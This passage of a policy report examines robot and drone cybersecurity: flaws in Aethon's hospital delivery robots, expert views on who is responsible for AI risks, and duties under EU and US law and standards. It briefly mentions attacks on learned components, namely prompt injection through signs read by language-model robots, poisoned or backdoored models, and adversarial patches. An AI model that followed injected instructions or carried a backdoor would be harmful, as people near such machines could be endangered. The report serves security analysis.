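Cynerio found five flaws. The server left its security checks to code in the user's web browser, so it accepted commands from anyone who bypassed the browser. An attacker on the network could use the most serious flaw, also rated 9.8, to drive the robots, call lifts and open medicine drawers without logging in. The researchers did not try most of the dangerous actions because patients and staff were nearby.

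The robots at the first hospital had no internet connection. Cynerio then found several hospitals in the United States and elsewhere whose robot servers were open to the internet, and reports that it could have controlled those robots from its own laboratory. It warned the hospitals and reported the flaws to Aethon through CISA. Cynerio and Aethon said they had no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaws.

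Hospital IT teams could do little to secure the robots themselves. Cynerio concluded that the robots probably could not run the monitoring software used on ordinary computers. IT staff could still have isolated the robots from other equipment, but *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) notes that hospitals routinely run undivided or weakly divided networks.

Unlike Universal Robots, Aethon took charge of the repair. It patched the fleets at its customers' hospitals, and some robots needed new firmware and an updated operating system. It also changed the firewalls at hospitals with exposed robots to block public access while the patches went out. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* reports that Aethon checked every site for an active firewall and installed the new software version. HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, passed the warning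 on to hospitals on April 13.

Relying on the maker therefore worked well for repairing these flaws but badly for preventing them, since Aethon had sold the server with the flaws and an outsider found them. It also requires a hospital to let the maker change its systems, so an attacker who breaks into the maker may be able to reach many hospitals at once.

Cynerio sells security for hospital devices, so it benefits from publicising the flaws, but CISA and Aethon confirmed them. The case is weak evidence about how often hospitals detect such problems themselves, because a flaw that hospital staff found and fixed with the maker might never become public.

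Neither the Aethon flaws nor the factory-arm flaw involved a learned component, so an AI security team that tested only models would have missed them all.

### Whom AI experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who is responsible for dealing with 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. One risk was attacks on AI systems and the software tools and hardware behind them. Experts rated only risks they knew about, and 103 claimed expertise in this one.

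The experts rated responsibility from 1 to 5. For nearly all 24 risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies had similarly high ratings. The experts gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Members of the public and others affected by AI systems received 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

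Some experts disagreed with the emphasis on model developers in security. One called it wrong-headed, arguing that the vulnerability is in the whole system and that no system can be expected to secure itself. This expert said the organisation that deploys the model has to find and reduce the weaknesses around it. A developer that offers its model as an online service would then be responsible as a deployer. Saeri and colleagues selected comments that reflected views shared by several experts, but did not count how many held this one.

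Another expert supports part of this argument. This expert wrote that language models do not reliably separate instructions by source, so protection has to come from outside the model, and that those outside safeguards also make mistakes. The prompt-injection experiments on robots are consistent with this, as are the two cases above, where better models would have made no difference.

For a robot, however, the dissenting view shifts responsibility mainly from the model's developer to the company that assembles the machine, and not necessarily to the hospital or factory that uses it. Saeri and colleagues define a deployer as an organisation that implements AI in products or services, for its own use or for customers. A robot maker that builds another firm's language model into its product fits that definition. A hospital that uses the finished robot may fit better under "AI user", which covers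 those who rely on AI without significantly changing it.

The ratings also combined who ought to act, who is able to, and whose actions contribute to the harm. A model developer could score highly because it has the most skilled staff, even if an expert thought the robot maker ought to take the lead. The study asked about AI in general rather than robots in particular, and its experts included 102 people from universities but only nine from leading AI companies.

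Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, divide the work by profession instead of by organisation. Their paper makes an argument and does not include a survey. They make software developers responsible for defending against altered inputs, and the staff who test and run deployed systems responsible for securing sensors. Network and IT security staff protect the communication links and the operating system. Data scientists deal with backdoors hidden in a model, and they work with network staff to stop attackers who repeatedly probe the model and adapt.

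A hospital with an IT security team but no data scientists could secure the communication links and perhaps the operating system, if the robot's maker gave it access. It would need the maker for almost everything else. The dissenting expert is right that someone has to secure the whole system, but most robot buyers would probably lack the staff to do it alone.

Gupta and Dasgupta also leave out safety engineers and production managers, who would decide whether to stop a robot that was behaving strangely. They do not make anyone responsible for poisoned training data, because they consider only attacks on systems already in use. In 2021, they thought adversarial attacks did not yet justify measures much beyond ordinary cybersecurity. Known attacks on robots and aircraft since then support that judgement, although robots that take instructions from a language model were not yet common when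 they wrote.

### Military testing

Armed forces are more likely than hospitals or police forces to receive the information they need about a machine's autonomy, as noted earlier. Sheh and colleagues add that secrecy and specialisation make it hard for civilian users to benefit from what the military has learned.

The military also vets some drones before buying them. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit created Blue UAS, a list of approved drones (described by Sheh and colleagues, 2024). The assessment mainly concerned the manufacturer, including its cybersecurity, supply chain and links to foreign countries. It focused less on how a unit would connect the drone to its other systems, where a mistake by an integrator or operator could expose the drone.

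Testing the AI itself is harder. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies found that the Air Force had not yet developed a standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems under operational conditions and against realistic threats.

The main change since then is that the Pentagon has started funding a specialised team of attackers through DARPA's SABER programme. The results of the programme's trials are not yet public, so there is no evidence of how well the team can find weaknesses or how many systems it could test in a year.

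Even the Pentagon buys some of this skill from contractors, through the SABER contracts. This is a sensible start because few people know how to attack sensors, radio links and learned models together. But the armed forces will eventually need a team that remains after the programme ends, because a new model version or a different camera can introduce weaknesses that the first test could not have found.

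## What laws and standards require of makers, operators and deployers

The European Union has the most detailed security rules for robots, but most of them had yet to take effect in December 2026. The broadest is the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). It applies to almost any hardware or software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based. Manufacturers have had to report attacks since September 11, 2026, and their other duties begin on December 11, 2027.

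The act covers warehouse carts, household robots and small camera drones. It excludes aircraft with an EU aviation certificate, medical devices, cars and products made solely for defence, so a surgical robot or a self-driving taxi has to meet other rules.

### What manufacturers have to build and maintain

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess the security risks of their products, including risks to users' health and safety. Products must go on sale with no known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They must also control access and protect commands and settings from unauthorised changes. The requirements also cover any cloud service that the robot needs to work and that the manufacturer is responsible for. A manufacturer would be unlikely to meet these requirements if its whole fleet shared one password or if any customer could command any robot.

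The act can move a duty from one party to another, as the example of PX4, the open-source autopilot, shows. Giving away free software is not a commercial activity under the act. An organisation that sustains such software for commercial use is a "steward", which needs a security policy but cannot be fined. A company that builds PX4 into a drone and sells it is a manufacturer, and is fully responsible for the components it took from others. PX4's developers leave the integrator to turn on message signing. From December 2027, a company that sells a finished drone with signing off will have to explain why that is a secure default. The exception is a tailor-made product, for which the maker and a business customer can agree on other settings.

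Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. The support period has to reflect how long people will use the product, so five years would normally be too short for a factory arm built to last fifteen. Buyers must be able to see the date support ends when they buy the product. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must supply security updates separately from new features. This could help factories that put off updates because a new software version may change how an arm moves.

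Most manufacturers may assess their own compliance. The act sets a stricter procedure for products it lists as "important", which include home security cameras and internet-connected toys that talk or film. The maker of a listed toy needs an outside assessment unless it fully follows recognised standards or holds a suitable certificate. Industrial robots are not on the list, so their makers may assess their own compliance without meeting either condition.

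### Reporting attacks

When a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send details. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due a month later. Reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through the agency's Single Reporting Platform (SRP). The manufacturer must also warn affected users.

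Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the duty to report exploited flaws covers products already on the market. If strangers again got past the PIN on a robot vacuum, as they did in American homes in 2024, and the model was also sold in Europe, its maker would have a day to report it. A flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated does not trigger the duty, so Unitree would not have to report the two attack routes into its humanoid unless it learned that somebody had used them.

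The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers and, to a limited extent, open-source stewards to report. A hospital that finds that its delivery robots have been hacked may report voluntarily, but the act does not require it to. NCSC Ireland's government page *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes the duty more broadly than the act does, stating that "all entities" must now report.

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers larger organisations in sectors such as health, energy and some kinds of manufacturing. It requires them to manage security risks, train staff and report significant incidents, with first deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. NIS2 applies to an organisation's networks and systems in general, and covers robots only as part of these. A small warehouse company could easily fall outside its scope, in which case neither law would require the company to report an attack.

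These reports could eventually improve the limited record of attacks on robots. ENISA must produce its first trend analysis by September 2028, but the individual reports are not public by default.

### Machinery, AI and a postponement

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, treats some security failures as safety failures. Under its section on protection against corruption, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record interventions in that software. A related section requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

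These duties can fall on an integrator, because a company that combines an arm, a gripper and a conveyor into a working cell is normally the cell's manufacturer. It has to assess the whole cell, even if each part came with its own paperwork. According to the Cyber Resilience Act, the two laws overlap and complying with one can help a manufacturer comply with the other, but the manufacturer has to show that it does.

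Under EU product-liability law, a manufacturer cannot use a notice or contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Universal Robots claims that customers who skip an update release it from all liability, but a worker hurt by a defective arm could still bring a claim against the company. Whether the factory can recover its own losses may depend on its contract.

The AI Act deals directly with learned components. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, including through poisoned data and adversarial examples. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed this duty and changed how it applies to robots. For high-risk uses such as remote biometric identification, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from August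 2027 to August 2, 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date in August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, describes this change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

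Machinery makers get a single set of rules. The omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over into machinery law, including cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which requires deployers of high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it and to monitor how it works. A factory using a robot with such AI may therefore never have those duties under EU machinery law, although other workplace rules still apply.

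Many robots will not count as high-risk. An AI system in machinery generally qualifies only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and the machine also needs an outside safety assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment when machine learning performs a safety function. A robot that uses a simple conventional controller to avoid collisions would probably not need one, even if a language model chooses all its tasks. That design is sensible, but it leaves the planner outside the only EU requirement that names adversarial attacks. A false sign could still send the robot to the wrong place without causing a collision.

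### Standards for factory and service robots

Technical standards turn general duties into specific tests. They are usually voluntary, but a law or contract can make them compulsory. In the EU, if a product follows an officially recognised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. Part 1 addresses the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 addresses the integrator who builds the robot into a cell.

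IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial control systems, divides the work most clearly, with separate documents for component suppliers, for integrators and maintenance firms, and for plant owners. The owner groups equipment into zones, limits the connections between them and chooses a target security level for each. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. A plant that followed the series would have had fewer problems with the flat networks described earlier. But the series was designed for conventional control systems, and a product can meet it without anyone testing how its object detector responds to a printed patch.

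China's GB/T 45502-2025 sets general information-security requirements for service robots, such as cleaning, delivery and reception robots. The "T" means the standard is recommended, so Chinese robot makers do not automatically have to follow it.

The United States has no general law on robot security comparable to the Cyber Resilience Act. Sheh and colleagues show how drone users could apply NIST's frameworks for cybersecurity and AI risk, but both frameworks are voluntary.

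### Certified aircraft and the organisations that fly them

Aviation law treats the design and operation of an aircraft separately. For design, the main security method is in DO-326A and ED-202A, the American and European editions of the same document. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, identifies how an attacker could reach each system and how that would affect the flight, from a nuisance to the loss of the aircraft. It then adds protection in proportion to the severity and shows the regulator that the protection works. It needs approval before the aircraft enters service. Manufacturers of warehouse robots face no comparable check.

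The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long set network-security conditions separately for each new connected aircraft design. In August 2024, it proposed replacing them with a standing rule. Under both approaches, the company seeking design approval has to protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access. Airlines that fly such aircraft need an FAA-authorised network security programme, which covers matters such as who may load software during maintenance.

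In the EU, the Part-IS rules apply to aviation organisations, not aircraft. One regulation has covered designers, manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and another has covered airlines, maintenance firms, flight schools and air traffic services since February 2026. CAA Latvia's *Civil aviation personnel*, the national aviation authority's list of rules, describes the subject of Part-IS as information-security risks "with a potential impact on aviation safety". Sassofia (2026), a training firm, describes a later amendment for organisations that operate under their own declaration rather than a formal approval.

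Part-IS requires each organisation to assess its risks, detect and respond to incidents, and report serious ones to its regulator within 72 hours. It must also have enough competent staff to do this work. This requirement is more specific about skills than anything in the Cyber Resilience Act, whose article on skills calls for governments to promote training.

The EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, is developing guidance on machine learning. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to identify security threats specific to machine learning, reduce them and verify that the protection works. The paper covers models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on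 AI safety components. This is a weaker obligation than the one for machinery, where the new rules must reflect those requirements.

### Small drones

A small drone usually has no aviation certificate, so its manufacturer comes under the Cyber Resilience Act. The operator comes under the EU's drone rules, which require measures against unlawful interference and unauthorised access for flights that need an authorisation, including many beyond the pilot's sight. An electricity company that needs an authorisation to inspect pylons by drone therefore could not leave security entirely to the manufacturer.

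In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Manufacturers would have to declare that their drones meet accepted standards, including for cybersecurity, and operators would need policies to protect their networks and data from intruders. The proposal is one of the few texts that give both manufacturers and operators a security duty for the same small aircraft. The drones would also have to be made in the United States or in a country with a suitable airworthiness agreement.

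### Restrictions by country of origin

On December 22, 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, a register of equipment it treats as a national security risk. New models on the list cannot get the radio authorisation they need for sale in the United States. Owners can keep flying the drones they have, and shops can keep selling models the FCC had already authorised.

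The government argued that foreign-made drones could be used for surveillance, data theft and attacks on American soil, and that relying on foreign suppliers was itself a weakness. Testing cannot fully remove the first concern, because manufacturers control their drones' updates. A drone that passes an audit could later receive hostile software, perhaps because the manufacturer's government ordered it.

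The FCC's listing depends on where a drone comes from, regardless of how secure it is. It covers an untested Chinese drone and a thoroughly tested Swiss one, but not an American drone with an unsigned radio link. In January 2026, the FCC temporarily exempted drones on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list, which restores some vetting, and drones with enough American content, which is another test of origin.

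DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, has challenged the listing in a US appeals court, arguing that the FCC exceeded its authority and denied it a fair process. A defence law had given national security agencies a year to audit DJI's equipment, with the company to be listed automatically if none did. No agency completed an audit in that time, so the listing is not evidence that anyone tested DJI's drones and found them insecure.

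EU law allows similar measures. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, member states can restrict products or suppliers for non-technical reasons, such as a foreign government's influence over a manufacturer, and public buyers can set stricter conditions for what they purchase. Member states cannot add their own technical security requirements for putting a product on the market.

### Who has which duty

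The table covers robots and drones in the EU, where the rules are most complete. "Gap" means no text discussed here clearly assigns that party the duty. An integrator that counts as the manufacturer of a finished system also takes on the developer's duties for it.

| Duty | Developer | Integrator | Deployer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027; design approval for certified aircraft | Machinery Regulation from January 2027, for a finished cell | NIS2 or Part-IS, if covered; drone rules for authorised flights | Gap |
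| Secure updates | Must supply them during the support period | Gap after handover, unless the contract covers it | NIS2 or Part-IS in general terms, if covered | Gap |
| Model integrity | Explicit only for high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Gap, unless it is the provider of the high-risk system | Gap | Gap |
| Staff competence | General AI literacy | General AI literacy | General AI literacy; security training under NIS2 or Part-IS, if covered | Gets training from the deployer |
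| Monitoring | Must build in logging and track vulnerabilities | Gap, unless the contract covers it | NIS2 or Part-IS, if covered; otherwise a gap | Gap |
| Incident reporting | Exploited flaws and severe incidents, since September 2026 | Gap | NIS2 or Part-IS, if covered; otherwise a gap | Gap, except for aircrew, who must report certain safety events |

The operator's column is mostly empty because the law usually places duties on the organisation and leaves it to instruct its staff. That is reasonable if the deployer has duties to pass on. A small company outside NIS2 has few, so nobody in its warehouse is required to watch for intruders or install the updates that the manufacturer must provide.

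Laws and standards cover model integrity least well. The developer of an ordinary robot has a general duty to protect data and programs from tampering, which should cover replacing the model's files. It is less clear that the duty covers a model that was poisoned before the developer bought it, or one that works as designed but follows instructions on a stranger's sign.

### Who reassesses a retrained model

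Suppose a warehouse robot's object detector needs retraining to recognise a new kind of pallet. The retrained model might recognise the pallets but miss people in dark clothing, or contain a backdoor from the new training images. Whether anyone has to reassess the robot depends on who does the retraining.

If the manufacturer retrains the model, the main question is whether the update is a "substantial modification", which can require a new conformity assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance*, defines this as a change after sale that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Under the act, a security update that only reduces risk does not normally count, but a feature update can count if it adds a risk that the original assessment did not foresee. A manufacturer that planned for regular retraining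 may therefore avoid a full reassessment each time. It would still have to keep its risk assessment up to date, but the act does not specify which tests a retrained model has to pass.

An integrator that retrains the model and supplies the changed robot commercially can become the manufacturer in law. The integrator is then responsible for the part it changed, or for the whole robot if the change affects the security of the whole.

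The hardest case is a warehouse company that retrains a robot's model itself. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, states that whoever makes or commissions a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. But under Article 22 of the act, this applies only if that party also makes the modified product available on the market. A company that keeps the robot for its own use does not appear to meet this condition. The Commission's final guidance, from July 2026, is not binding, so a court could decide otherwise.

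The Machinery Regulation closes part of this gap because it also covers businesses that modify machines for their own use, but only if the change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk enough to require further protective measures. The company would have to test the retrained model to find out whether the retraining had done either, and no rule clearly requires this test.

Fourth, another firm may retrain the model without telling anyone at the warehouse. Many robots use a language model over the internet, and its supplier can replace it at any time. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so the model may not count as part of the product. The robot's manufacturer must still take care when using outside components, and the AI Act requires a written agreement with the supplier for high-risk systems. Neither rule guarantees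 that anyone will repeat the robot's security tests whenever the model changes.

The AI Act has its own test for substantial modification, and the Commission must issue guidelines on it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that these were still in preparation. The omnibus gives manufacturers a reason to leave older designs unchanged. Where the AI Act applies directly, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design. Retraining a detector to resist a newly discovered attack might count as such a change, so the exemption could discourage updates that security requires.

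The rules are much clearer for certified aircraft. Retraining a model that is part of the approved design counts as a design change, so the company responsible for the design must get the new model approved or approve it itself under powers the regulator has granted. This process is safer but slower, and the delay is a serious drawback if an attacker already has a pattern that fools the current model.

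### Whether anyone has to understand attacks on models

No binding text described here requires a developer, integrator, deployer or operator to employ someone who understands adversarial examples, poisoning or prompt injection. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest, because a developer could hardly protect a high-risk system from these attacks without such a person. But it regulates the product and leaves staffing to the company. Part-IS requires competent security staff but does not list attacks on models among the things they must know.

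The AI Act's general duty on staff knowledge has become weaker. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the omnibus, they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level. A short course on using a chatbot responsibly might satisfy this duty, but it would not help a technician recognise a poisoned model.

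The omnibus sets stricter requirements for the outside bodies that assess AI products. It introduces codes for types of AI, such as systems that process images or use generative models, so that an assessor's official approval matches its expertise. The list has no code for machinery, because machinery now follows its own regulation. An assessor of robots will therefore need to show competence in AI through the machinery rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to put the new AI requirements for machinery into effect.

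### Duties on paper and evidence of compliance

The Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements apply from December 2027, so a CE mark on a robot sold in December 2026 is not evidence that the robot meets them. Even after the requirements apply, the mark will often rest on the manufacturer's own assessment. National authorities will be able to demand documents, run coordinated checks on a type of product and order recalls, and the maximum fine will be €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. How reliably the mark shows compliance will depend on how often authorities use these powers on robots.

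The Linux Foundation survey described earlier found low awareness of the act shortly before the first deadline. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), by the security vendor Greenbone, cited that survey in June and warned that most companies treating the act as a matter for 2027 were already behind.

A count of reports to ENISA would not measure compliance either. If robot makers filed none in the first year, there may have been no attacks on their products, or the makers may have missed them or not reported them. Independent audits would be better evidence. Researchers could repeat the audits described earlier on the models on sale in Europe in 2028 and look for the same kinds of flaw.
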